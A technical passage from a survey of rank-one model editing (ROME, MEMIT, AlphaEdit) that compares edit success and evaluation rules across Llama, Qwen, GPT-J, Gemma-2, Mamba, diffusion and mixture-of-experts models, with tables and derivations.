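The difference between models is clearest with MEMIT, which scores more than 17 points lower on Llama-3 than on GPT-2 XL and 22 points lower than on GPT-J. AlphaEdit changes the same matrices in the same layers, yet its score on Llama-3 lies between its scores on the two GPT models. Chen and colleagues' DOW-KE also edits these layers, but trains the weight updates directly on the final answer. It scores 90.8 on Llama-3, 90.9 on GPT-J and 87.7 on GPT-2 XL. Llama-3's down-projections can therefore store 2,000 new facts, and MEMIT's low score on this model is more likely due to how it protects the matrices' existing knowledge.

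Its settings are one possible cause. Fang and colleagues used $\lambda = 15{,}000$ for both GPT-J and Llama-3. When Yoon and colleagues wrote a single batch of 1,024 facts into layer 1 of Llama-3, the score was 73.5 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, 86.5 at 50,000 and 83.2 at 100,000. The best value for one layer and one batch may not suit five layers and twenty batches, but the experiment suggests a value that works for GPT-J can be too low for Llama-3.

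The gap also depends on how many edits are made. Park and colleagues made 1,000 sequential edits to the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, using MEMIT on the same layers in batches of 100. By the same kind of probability comparison, MEMIT scored 82.6 on Llama-3 and 85.0 on GPT-J, a gap of only 2.4 points. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues tested only facts that each model already knew. Still, much of the difference may arise between 1,000 and 2,000 edits.

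Edits can also work poorly when batches are very large or very small. Yoon and colleagues divided 4,096 edits to Llama-3 into batches of different sizes and got the best results with 1,024 facts at a time. A single batch of 4,096 gave the worst efficacy and generalization, although it preserved neighboring facts better. When Park and colleagues cut MEMIT's batches from 100 facts to 10, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 collapsed, scoring zero on a test that requires the model to generate the answer. GPT-J still scored 46.1, but it collapsed too when they edited one fact at a time.

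### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Park and colleagues scored the same edited models in two ways. The first is the usual comparison of two probabilities, and the second requires every token of the right answer to be the model's top choice. For neighboring facts, the right answer is the original one. The test uses only facts the model already knew, so specificity before editing is 100 under both rules. In the table, each method made 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits, ROME to layer 5 and MEMIT to several layers.

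| Model | Method | Efficacy, compared | Specificity, compared | Score, compared | Efficacy, generated | Specificity, generated | Score, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ROME | 67.1 | 49.4 | 59.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 49.6 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROME | 76.7 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 51.6 | 14.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 90.8 | 71.1 | 82.6 | 76.2 | 28.2 | 48.3 |
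| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.9 | 67.8 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 35.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 92.2 | 75.8 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 9.2 | 22.6 |

After 1,000 ROME edits, Llama-3 ranked the new answer above the old one in two thirds of cases but would have generated it in none. MEMIT does best on Qwen when scored by ranking and worst when scored by generation. The difference comes mainly from specificity. Qwen still ranks a neighbor's true answer above the inserted one in 75.8% of cases, but would generate the true answer in only 9.2%. In most of the remaining cases, it would generate neither. The Qwen figures warrant some caution because RECT, another method in the same tables, has identical generalization and specificity under both scoring rules, which looks like a copying error.

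A second scoring choice is whether to use teacher forcing for answers of several tokens, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts the next one. This makes no difference if the test requires every token to be right, because a model that predicts them all correctly would have generated the same text on its own. It matters when the test gives credit for each token separately, as zsRE often does. For example, a model that would never have generated "Massachusetts" can still earn credit for continuing it with "Institute of Technology".

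Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how much this affects specificity. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of the zsRE questions used to check for side effects, and another language model judged that only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Token accuracy under teacher forcing was 40.6% on the questions where the answers agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depends on whether the model knows the fact.

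In the AlphaEdit experiments, Llama-3's zsRE specificity was already low before editing, at 31.9, and was 32.6 after 2,000 edits, so the lack of a drop is weak evidence that the edits left other knowledge intact. Requiring the whole answer to match the reference doesn't fix zsRE either, because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Only 0.5% of Llama-3's correct answers passed that test.

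As a baseline for a better test, Liu and colleagues compare the model with itself, using the distribution over the next token at the end of each unrelated question:

$$D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(q)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(q)$ is the distribution before the edit and $f_{\theta^*}(q)$ is the one after it. The divergence is zero if the distribution hasn't changed, and computing it requires no reference answer. Adding it to the tests of any new port would take little compute, since it needs one forward pass per question on each model.

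Park and colleagues made a similar comparison on zsRE, checking whether the start of the model's answer stayed the same. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the first token was unchanged in 77.9% of cases for GPT-J, 30.1% for Llama-3 and 15.7% for Qwen2.5. The older GPT-J's lead was much smaller when they compared the first four tokens, where the figures were 23.2%, 19.2% and 9.3%. GPT-J's result drops abruptly at the third token, so its answers may often open with two stock tokens, such as line breaks, that almost no edit changes.

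*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) closely matched AlphaEdit's reported efficacy, generalization and specificity on all three original models. None of these tests requires reading what the model writes, and the edited models' longer texts were incoherent. Llama-3 scored 3.4 for consistency, against 32.4 in the original paper. A fault in the text-generation code explains part of this, since the unedited models also scored badly. Replacing that code improved the unedited models but not the edited ones, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the edits or another fault was responsible.

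### Architecture, size and tuning

Suresh and Hariharan also ran AlphaEdit on five newer models, with 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits in batches of 100. AlphaEdit differs from ROME but relies on the same keys and edits the same kind of matrix. The results use the probability comparison and cover more architectures under one protocol than the ROME results do.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity before | Specificity after |
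|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3 | 48.2 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 48.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

The three Llama models lose 20 to 25 points of specificity, and Qwen2.5-3B loses 4. Both families use SwiGLU, so its gate alone can't explain why Llama loses more. The GPT models, which have no gate, fall between them with losses of 8 and 12 points. Park and colleagues also found that Llama did worse than Qwen under their stricter rule. When AlphaEdit made its 1,000 edits one at a time, the score was 36.6 on Llama-3, 65.0 on Qwen2.5 and 72.8 on GPT-J.

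Size has a visible effect within the Llama family, where efficacy and generalization both rise from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one, although these models also differ in training. A comparison of Llama-3-8B with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL therefore reflects differences in size as well as architecture.

Gemma-2's failure has a plausible architectural cause. This model normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream:

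$$h' = h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Wk)$$

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. MEMIT and AlphaEdit first search for a change $\delta$ to the residual stream, then edit the matrices as if $\delta$ would reach the stream unaltered. In Gemma-2, RMSNorm rescales the sum $Wk + \delta$ before it reaches the stream, so the stream changes by something other than $\delta$. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescaling is the problem, but they did not test a version of the method that corrects for it.

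The original ROME should have less trouble with the extra normalization. It searches for $v_*$ as an output of the MLP, so if the code sets that output before the normalization, the gradient search takes the rescaling into account. Datta and colleagues' ROME edits to Gemma3-12B, which has the same extra normalization, support this. Still, making $v_*$ longer without changing its direction has almost no effect, so the search has to rely on changing the direction.

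The Phi-3 result is probably weak evidence about how well editing works. Before any edit, Phi-3 preferred the false answer in 46% of cases, compared with 8 to 22% for the other models. Because the test can't separate true from false answers in the unedited Phi-3, it can't measure the effect of an edit. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's fused matrix for the gate and up branches may disrupt the method. However, ROME needs only the input to the down-projection, which is still a separate matrix in Phi-3.

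They also continued to 10,000 edits on four models. At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48 and 50 on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, which suggests that all four had collapsed. But by 10,000 it had risen to 97.8 on GPT-J and 69.4 on Llama-3-8B, and collapsed models don't normally recover with further editing. Park and colleagues also measured an efficacy of 97.6 for AlphaEdit on Llama-3 after 5,000 edits. The low scores at 5,000 therefore seem more likely to come from an evaluation error than from a limit that every architecture reaches at the same point.

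GPT-J is an awkward reference for the older architecture because, according to Gupta and colleagues, it is easier to edit than other models and not the best one for evaluating a method. When they used MEMIT to write many facts into one layer at once, it worked for up to 4,096 facts on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 256 on Llama-2-7B. Llama-2's low figure again comes from editing the copied layer 5. Key width alone can't explain it, because Llama-2's keys are wider than GPT-2 XL's.

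The effect of instruction tuning on how well edits work is unknown, because none of these studies edited both the base and tuned versions of a model under the same protocol. Published tables sometimes leave unclear which version was edited. For example, Chen and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and listed their results beside figures copied from Fang and colleagues, who call their model only LLaMA3 (8B).

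Some failures occur in every architecture. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) reports tests in which multi-layer MEMIT wrote 100 facts at once into each of four models. Efficacy was 99 to 100% when every fact had a different subject, but fell to 27 to 38% when all the facts were about one invented person, John Smith. The key comes from the subject and the text before it, so these facts share a key, and one matrix can't return several values for the same key. Searching for a single value that serves all the facts together raised efficacy to 51 to 71%. The same conflict should affect ROME when it edits the same subject twice, because the new constraint replaces the old one.

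### Does early attention make Qwen harder to edit?

Tracing suggests that Qwen models rely more on early attention than GPT or Llama models do. If this made the MLP a poor place to edit, edits there should fail more often or carry over less well to paraphrases. Dong and colleagues' results for facts with different subjects allow a direct comparison:

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
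|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 77 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 77 | 93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 91 | 82 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model matches GPT-J on paraphrases, and the 7-billion-parameter one beats it. Llama-3 does better on paraphrases but worse on specificity. With only 100 facts, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

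The other studies show no consistent weakness in Qwen either. AlphaEdit generalized slightly less well on Qwen2.5-3B than on Llama-3.2-3B (88.8 against 90.9), but it did much less damage to neighboring facts on Qwen. In Park and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT's success on paraphrases, measured by the probability comparison, was 95.4 on Qwen, 88.8 on Llama-3 and 96.8 on GPT-J. Sequential ROME edits also left Qwen in better condition than Llama-3 or GPT-J.

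The only clearly bad result is MEMIT's generated specificity of 9.2 on Qwen. Early attention is an unlikely cause, because AlphaEdit edited MLPs in the same layers and scored 43.4, higher than its 31.0 on Llama-3. MEMIT's preservation settings are a more likely cause. The early-attention pattern therefore does not appear to make MLP edits worse in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The most direct test would be to make single ROME edits at every layer of a Qwen model and score them by the answers the model generates as well as by probability.

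## Editing Mamba, which has no MLP

GPT, Llama and Qwen models have an MLP in every layer, so ROME always has a down-projection to edit. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, has neither MLPs nor attention. It is a stack of identical blocks that serve the purpose of both, and each block contains three large matrices that ROME could edit. Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau tried editing each of the three in Mamba-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters and 64 blocks, and reported the results in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. All three worked over a wide range of layers, but the last matrix in the block, the counterpart of the down-projection, worked best.

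### The Mamba block

Mamba is a state-space model. It reads text from left to right and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size, the state, whereas a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. For token $i$, a block starts from the normalized residual stream $h_i$ and computes

$$a_i = W_a h_i, \qquad c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(a_{i-3},\dots,a_i)\big), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{SSM}(c_1,\dots,c_i)$$

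$$g_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h_i), \qquad o_i = W_o\,(s_i \odot g_i)$$

In Mamba-2.8b, $W_a$ expands $h_i$ from 2,560 numbers to the 5,120 of $a_i$. The convolution mixes each coordinate of $a_i$ with the same coordinate at the three previous tokens. The state-space step (SSM) then adds the result to the state and reads out $s_i$. In a separate branch, $W_g$ produces a gate $g_i$ of the same length. The block multiplies $s_i$ by $g_i$, uses $W_o$ to map the product back to 2,560 numbers, and adds this output $o_i$ to the residual stream.

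The state-space step keeps a small state vector $z$ for each coordinate of $c$ and updates it at every token:

$$z_i = A_i\, z_{i-1} + B_i\, c_i, \qquad s_i = R_i\, z_i$$

$A_i$ controls how much of the old state remains, $B_i$ controls how strongly the new input enters, and $R_i$ determines what the block reads out. ($R_i$ is written $C_i$ in papers on Mamba, but here $C$ is the key covariance.) All three depend on the current token, so the model can store some tokens strongly and ignore others.

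Only the convolution and the state move information between tokens, so they serve the role of attention. Nothing in the block corresponds exactly to an MLP. The matrix $W_o$ handles both the information that the state brings from earlier tokens and what the block adds about the current token.

### Three possible edits

ROME's formula applies unchanged to all three matrices. What differs is the key, the value, and the route by which the new information reaches the tokens after the subject:

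| Matrix | Key | Value | Route to later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | $h$ (2,560 numbers) | $a$ (5,120) | The convolution and state of the same block, then later blocks |
| $W_g$ | $h$ (2,560) | The gate before SiLU (5,120) | Later blocks only |
| $W_o$ | $s \odot g$ (5,120) | $o$ (2,560) | Later blocks only |

$W_o$ is the closest match to Llama's down-projection. Its input is also a gated product, with $s$ in place of the up branch, so $s$ or $g$ alone would be the wrong key for an edit. Its output goes straight to the residual stream.

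$W_a$ and $W_g$ receive the same vector, so they share a key and a key covariance. The row vector in the ROME update is therefore the same for both, and any other token receives the same share of the change from either edit. The edits differ only in how the layer uses the matrix's output. A new value from $W_g$ passes through SiLU and scales $s$ only at the subject's last token. A new value from $W_a$ enters the convolution at that token and the next three, then enters the state, which can carry it to the end of the text. It also changes $A$, $B$ and $R$ at those four tokens, since they depend on $c$.

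For these two matrices, the gradient search can place a trial vector at the matrix's output and run the rest of the model, without having to invert the gate or the state-space step. But the edit's effect on the block's output still varies with the surrounding text, as it does for the gate and up matrices of an MLP.

Edits to $W_a$ or $W_g$ have another problem in the first block. Mamba has no position embeddings, so the key there is just the normalized embedding of a single token, and an edit would apply in full to every name that ends in that token. The key of $W_o$ is safer because $s$ already contains information about the earlier tokens of the name.

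In common implementations, `in_proj` holds $W_a$ and $W_g$ as the upper and lower halves of one matrix, so an edit to either should change only its half of the rows. $W_o$ is `out_proj`. A hook on `out_proj` should record the right key, but the original Mamba code has a fast path that skips the hook by passing the `out_proj` weights directly to a combined GPU routine. Setting `use_fast_path` to `False` avoids this. The covariance for $W_o$ takes about 0.1 GB in 32-bit numbers. The sample size recommended for transformers, ten times the key width, would be 51,200 tokens here.

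### Tracing with swapped subjects

Before editing anything, Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts from the Relations dataset, covering six relations that included company headquarters, capital cities and people's occupations. They corrupted each prompt by replacing its subject with one that has a different answer, whereas Meng and colleagues had added noise to the subject. For example, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played" changes the answer from basketball to soccer. Both versions are ordinary text, but noise can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use.

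They then restored states from the clean run and measured the indirect effect as a share of the lost probability:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{restored} - p_{corrupted}}{p_{clean} - p_{corrupted}}$$

Here each $p$ is the probability of the original answer, so a value of 1 means full recovery.

Restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last subject token in early to middle layers and at the last prompt token in late layers. GPT models show the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues also restored states inside the block, over windows of ten layers. Restoring the block output $o$ had strong effects at both sites, while restoring the state-space output $s$ had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. Restoring the gate $g$ had very little effect at either site, though more at the early one.

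*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* reports the same tracing test on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset as Mamba. In Pythia, the MLP outputs had strong effects at the early site but not at the late one. No part of the Mamba block shows this pattern. Tracing therefore identifies the right token and a range of layers in Mamba, but not which matrix recalls the fact.

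Sharma and colleagues tried to isolate the contribution of $W_o$ by subtracting the effects of $s$ and $g$ from the effect of $o$. The late site disappeared and the early site remained, which they took as confirmation that $W_o$ mediates recall at the early site. But $W_o$ is a fixed matrix, so restoring $o$ is the same as restoring $s$ and $g$ together. Because the block multiplies $s$ and $g$, restoring both can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each, so the subtraction may not isolate $W_o$.

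For example, suppose one coordinate has $s = 3$ and $g = 2$ in the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. The product falls from 6 to 1. Restoring $s$ alone raises it by 2, restoring $g$ alone by 1, and restoring both by 5. The extra 2 comes from the multiplication, whatever $W_o$ contains. The result does suggest that the useful information at the early site is in the combination of $s$ and $g$. That is a good reason to edit $W_o$, the only one of the three matrices that receives this combination.

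### Blocking one path at a time

Sharma and colleagues learned more about the layers by adapting the severing test that Meng and colleagues had run on GPT-2 XL. They restored the residual stream at one layer and token, then held $s$, $g$ or $o$ at that token to its corrupted values in all layers.

At the last subject token, blocking $o$, $g$ or $s$ clearly reduced the effect of states restored before about layer 27 or 28. Blocking $o$ reduced it most, followed by $g$ and then $s$. The larger reduction from $o$ means little, because blocking $o$ also blocks the other two. Blocking the gate $g$ had a strong effect even though restoring it alone had achieved almost nothing, so recall seems to need the gate but also something else.

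The effect of restoring the residual stream shifts abruptly from the last subject token to the last prompt token near layer 46, counting from one. Up to that layer, the effect is strong at the subject token and almost zero at the last prompt token. After it, the effect is negligible at the subject token and jumps to 1.0 at the last prompt token. Blocking $s$ or $o$ at the last prompt token reduces the effect in layers 47 to 50, which suggests that the state carries the subject's information to that token around those layers. The shift is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

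The information that reaches the end of the prompt is sometimes simple to decode. For each of 26 factual relations, Sharma and colleagues used five examples to estimate a linear function of the subject's vector, then replaced the rest of the model's computation with that function. For 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, the function gave the right answer for more than half of the facts. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers.

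### Why attention knockout is harder in Mamba

In a transformer, an experimenter can stop one token from reading another by setting the attention weight between them to zero. This is attention knockout, and it shows when information moves. Mamba has no attention weights, but the state-space step is linear in $c$ once $A$, $B$ and $R$ have their values, so the contribution of token $q$ to the output at a later token $k$ has a formula:

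$$R_k \Big(\prod_{j=q+1}^{k} A_j\Big) B_q\, c_q$$

Subtracting this from $s_k$ should block the connection. When Sharma and colleagues tried it, Mamba could often still use the earlier token in copying and recall tasks.

The reason they give is the convolution, which mixes $a_q$ into $c$ at the next three tokens, so those tokens also carry the information. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", if each word is one token, the convolution at "downtown" still includes "Needle". Removing this part as well is difficult because SiLU follows the convolution, which leaves no single correct amount to subtract. Suppose the subject and its neighbor each contribute 1 to a coordinate. SiLU returns 1.76 for their sum and 0.73 for either alone, so the subject's share is 0.73 if it is added first and 1.03 if it is added second.

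Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, found this kind of movement in practice, using sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The convolutions in layer 39 shifted the names one position forward, and the layer's state-space step then stored them.

Sharma and colleagues settled for a coarser test that blocks a token's information from reaching all later tokens. According to the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, very early layers gather the parts of the subject's name at its last token, and layers 43 to 48 pass the result on to later tokens. Information from the other words moves in early to middle layers, where blocking it cut the probability of the right answer by up to half.

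Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, ran the finer test anyway. They set the connection between two tokens to zero in nine consecutive layers, without correcting for the convolution. They tested Mamba-1 (the original design), its successor Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly. In every model, blocking the path from the subject to the last token lowered the probability of the right answer, most at around 70% of the model's depth. In a 64-layer model, that is about layer 45, within the range Sharma and colleagues found with the coarser method.

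So the finer test can detect an important connection in Mamba, but a weak effect doesn't prove that no information passed, because some may have gone through the convolution. Endy and colleagues also found that when they stopped the last token in Mamba-1 from contributing to its own state in the final nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before, and they have no explanation for this. A model doesn't normally become certain by losing information, so the intervention may push it into states where probabilities are unreliable.

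They also grouped the coordinates by how slowly their states decay. Blocking the slowest third from the subject to the last token had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third had almost none. A coordinate that keeps 99% of its state at each token still has 94% after six tokens, but one that keeps half has less than 2%. So when $W_a$ is edited, only the slow coordinates can carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt within the same block.

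### ROME at every layer

Sharma and colleagues then applied ROME to each of the three matrices in every layer, using the first 2,000 CounterFact records, and evaluated the edits with the usual scores. For comparison, they made the same edits to the down-projections of Pythia-2.8b.

Edits to any of the three matrices scored high across a range of early to middle layers. Edits to $W_o$ had the best overall score and the best generalization, with specificity close to that of the other two. The scores are published only as curves, which are enough to rank the matrices but not to compare them exactly with the scores for Llama or GPT-J. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Mamba resembles transformers here, since edits to $W_o$ have good generalization and specificity at many layers.

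The weaknesses of the three matrices appear at different depths:

| Matrix | Where edits work less well |
|---|---|
| $W_a$ | Poor generalization in early layers |
| $W_g$ | Sudden drops at some middle layers; decline after about layer 43 |
| $W_o$ | Decline after about layer 43 |

Edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ become less effective at later layers, which fits the timing of recall. Layers 43 to 48 pass the subject's information to later tokens, and an edit to either matrix reaches those tokens only through later blocks. An edit at layer 43 or later therefore comes too late to change some of the information they receive. Sharma and colleagues describe this decline only for $W_g$ and $W_o$. Edits to $W_a$ may stay effective slightly later, by a few layers at most, because the new value enters the state of the same block.

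The paper reports that edits to $W_a$ in early layers generalize poorly, but the project page describes the problem as poor specificity. The block's structure makes the paper's version more plausible. $W_a$ and $W_g$ have the same key, so paraphrases and neighboring subjects receive the same share of either edit, yet edits to $W_g$ generalize well in early layers. The difference must come from what happens to each matrix's output. A new value from $W_a$ mixes with the three words after the subject and then passes through a state that every later word modifies. A paraphrase usually changes those words, so a value that works for the original wording may not work for the new one. This explanation is inferred from the formulas, and nobody has tested it directly.

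Edits to $W_g$ were unreliable at some middle layers and, according to the project page, unpredictable after layer 30. Tracing could have suggested $W_g$ as the natural place to edit, because the gate was the only state with more effect at the early site than at the late one. This mismatch agrees with the finding of Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to edit success.

Someone editing Mamba-2.8b should therefore start with $W_o$ and sweep the layers before 43, which is about two thirds of the way through the model. For a Mamba model of another size, the same fraction is only a starting point, since Sharma and colleagues edited no other Mamba model. They also report no long sequences of edits, which caused the largest problems in Llama, and their scores compare the probabilities of two answers without checking what the model would generate. The public code for *Locating and Editing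 Factual Associations in Mamba* includes the tracing and the ROME edits, so an editor can add tests of long edit sequences and generated text without porting the method again.

### Does left-to-right order localize recall?

Mamba and GPT models have very different components, yet both recall facts at the last token of the subject. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because both read from left to right. Such a model can't identify the Space Needle at "Space", because the name might continue in another way. It can first recognize the subject at the last token of the name, and recognition is useful there because the model uses the result when it processes later tokens. Sharma and colleagues expect other left-to-right models to recall facts at the same place.

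Mamba itself is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on attention or MLPs. The knockout results on Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba are weaker support because they show when subject information reaches the prompt's last token, not where the model recalls it.

Models that process text in both directions, such as masked diffusion models, allow a stronger test because every token of a name can use information from the whole name. If reading order makes the last token special, that token should have no special role in these models.

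Park and Jo compared diffusion language models with left-to-right models of similar size. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, had an early MLP site at the last subject token, though the effect was weaker and more spread out than in Llama-3-8B. This difference remained when they compared only facts on which the two models were about equally confident. Dream is a poor test because it may have inherited the pattern from Qwen2.5, whose weights it started from.

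Editing gave similar results. Park and Jo used MEMIT to write 500 facts at once and compared different token positions for the edit. In both LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token and also worked well at the first, but success fell sharply just after the subject.

A model can therefore recall facts at the last subject token without processing text left to right. Left-to-right order may still strengthen the pattern, since the peak was weaker in LLaDA, but LLaDA also differs from Llama in its training data and objective. The narrower prediction that other left-to-right models will recall facts at the same place remains open because so few architectures have been tested.

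Reading order has a clearer effect on what the key contains. In a left-to-right model, the state at the subject can't depend on later words, so "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle opened in" give the same key if the text before the subject is the same. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found that the subject's state does depend on later words in LLaDA, where the first attention layer brings the wording of the question into the subject's position before the MLPs retrieve the fact.

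Yuchen Guo and colleagues established this by restricting what the subject's tokens could attend to in that layer. When these tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, 84% of the layer's effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. The position of recall in LLaDA depends on which name is visible, since the same process took place at the object when the prompt gave the object and hid the subject.

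ROME edits to a GPT model work in only one direction. In diffusion models, Guo and colleagues could write a separate association at the object, which raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. A Mamba model can't form the same kind of key, because at the subject's last token it has not yet read the rest of the sentence.

Published results conflict on how well edits to diffusion models work. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) reports failures with ROME and MEMIT on LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA, and argues that edits should follow the steps in which these models fill in words rather than token order. Park and Jo's results suggest a narrower problem. On CounterFact, where most answers are a single token, their edits succeeded in 82 to 86% of cases in LLaDA and 93 to 95% in Dream. Success fell as answers grew longer, but including partly filled answers in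 the search for $v_*$ restored much of it. The edit location was therefore suitable, and the failure came from how the models generate longer answers.

### Mamba-2, RWKV and hybrid models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published rank-one edit of Mamba-2, RWKV (another family of recurrent language models) or a model that combines attention with state-space layers. Existing work studies or steers these models without writing a fact into a weight matrix. Endy and colleagues mention editing as a possible use of their knockout results but made no edits. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose found that several interpretability tools for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* multiplies selected activations by a constant while the model runs. This improved performance by an average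 of 8.27% across five state-space models and six benchmarks, but it doesn't change individual facts.

The structure of these models still shows where a first attempt could begin. Mamba-2 keeps the gated product and the output matrix $W_o$ but adds a normalization between them, so the key for $W_o$ is the normalized product. A hook on the input of $W_o$ records this key automatically. Because the normalization comes before $W_o$, it doesn't rescale the new value, unlike Gemma-2's extra normalization. Editing the input side would be riskier than in the original Mamba, because the fused input matrix also produces the inputs to $A$, $B$ and $R$. Code that assumes the matrix has two equal halves would change the wrong rows.

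RWKV has a part that resembles an MLP, but in versions 4 to 6 a gate multiplies the output of its last matrix:

$$m = \sigma(r) \odot (Wk)$$

Here $r$ depends on the current token and the one before it, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1. ROME can still find a value for $Wk$ by gradient search, but the gate controls how much of it reaches the residual stream, so a new context can weaken the edit even if the key stays the same. Version 7 removed this gate, so its last matrix is closer to GPT-2's down-projection.

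Hybrid models have more than one kind of matrix to edit. Jamba, for example, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer and adds mixture-of-experts layers, according to Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*. It also has ordinary MLPs. Facts could be recoverable from the MLPs, from the $W_o$ matrices of the Mamba layers or from both. Results on pure Mamba can't show which, because it has no MLP. A first sweep should therefore test the MLP down-projections and the $W_o$ matrices separately, using each matrix's own covariance.

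## Dividing one edit among the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single MLP of a dense model with many small ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, while GPT-OSS-20B has 32 and uses 4. The subject of an edit therefore has several keys in the same layer, one for each active expert, and the editor must decide how much of the new value each expert should supply. Least squares determines these amounts and gives one rank-one update for each active expert.

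### The router and the experts' keys

The router has one learned vector $e_n$ for each expert. For an input $x$, it gives each expert the score $s_n = x^\top e_n$, selects the set $S$ of the $K$ experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$g_n = \frac{\exp(s_n)}{\sum_{j\in S} \exp(s_j)}\ \text{ for } n \in S, \qquad g_n = 0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $g_n$ is a single number, unlike the gate vector $g$ inside a gated MLP. Each expert is a complete gated MLP with its own three matrices. It forms its own key $k_n$, the product of its gate and up branches, and multiplies this key by its own down-projection $W_n$. The output of the layer is

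$$m = \sum_{n\in S} g_n W_n k_n$$

Maksimov and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts layer as a mixture of associative memories. All the keys come from the same $x$ and have the same length, but each expert computes its key with different matrices, so the first coordinate of one key is unrelated to the first coordinate of another. Averaging the keys would produce a vector that no down-projection ever receives.

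Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. *VideoEditor-MoE* (2026) describes DeepSeekMoE as adding their outputs without a router weight, so $g_n = 1$ for each. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B have none, but the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one alongside its 256 routed experts.

The weights don't always add up to 1, even for routed experts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) gives a formula for OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite that divides by the sum over all experts, so the active experts' weights add up to less than 1. Recording the weights from the running model is safest.

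Recording the keys can take more work than in a dense model. Some implementations store all of a layer's down-projections in one three-dimensional array, so the experts have no separate modules whose inputs a hook could record, and the code has to compute the keys itself. This is easy to get wrong for GPT-OSS, which clips both branches and adds 1 to the up branch before multiplying them. The array's last two dimensions can also be in the opposite order from those of an ordinary Llama matrix, as Maksimov and colleagues note for Qwen3.

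### The update for one fact

Suppose the gradient search has found $v_*$, the output that the whole layer should return at the subject's last token. The missing output is

$$r = v_* - \sum_{n} g_n W_n k_n$$

where the sum includes any shared experts. Each active expert gets a change $\Delta_n$. Together the changes should supply $r$ while staying small, which Gu and colleagues express for many facts at once. For a single fact, and leaving ordinary text aside for now, their objective becomes

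$$\min_{\{\Delta_n\}}\ \Big\|\sum_n g_n \Delta_n k_n - r\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_n \|\Delta_n\|^2$$

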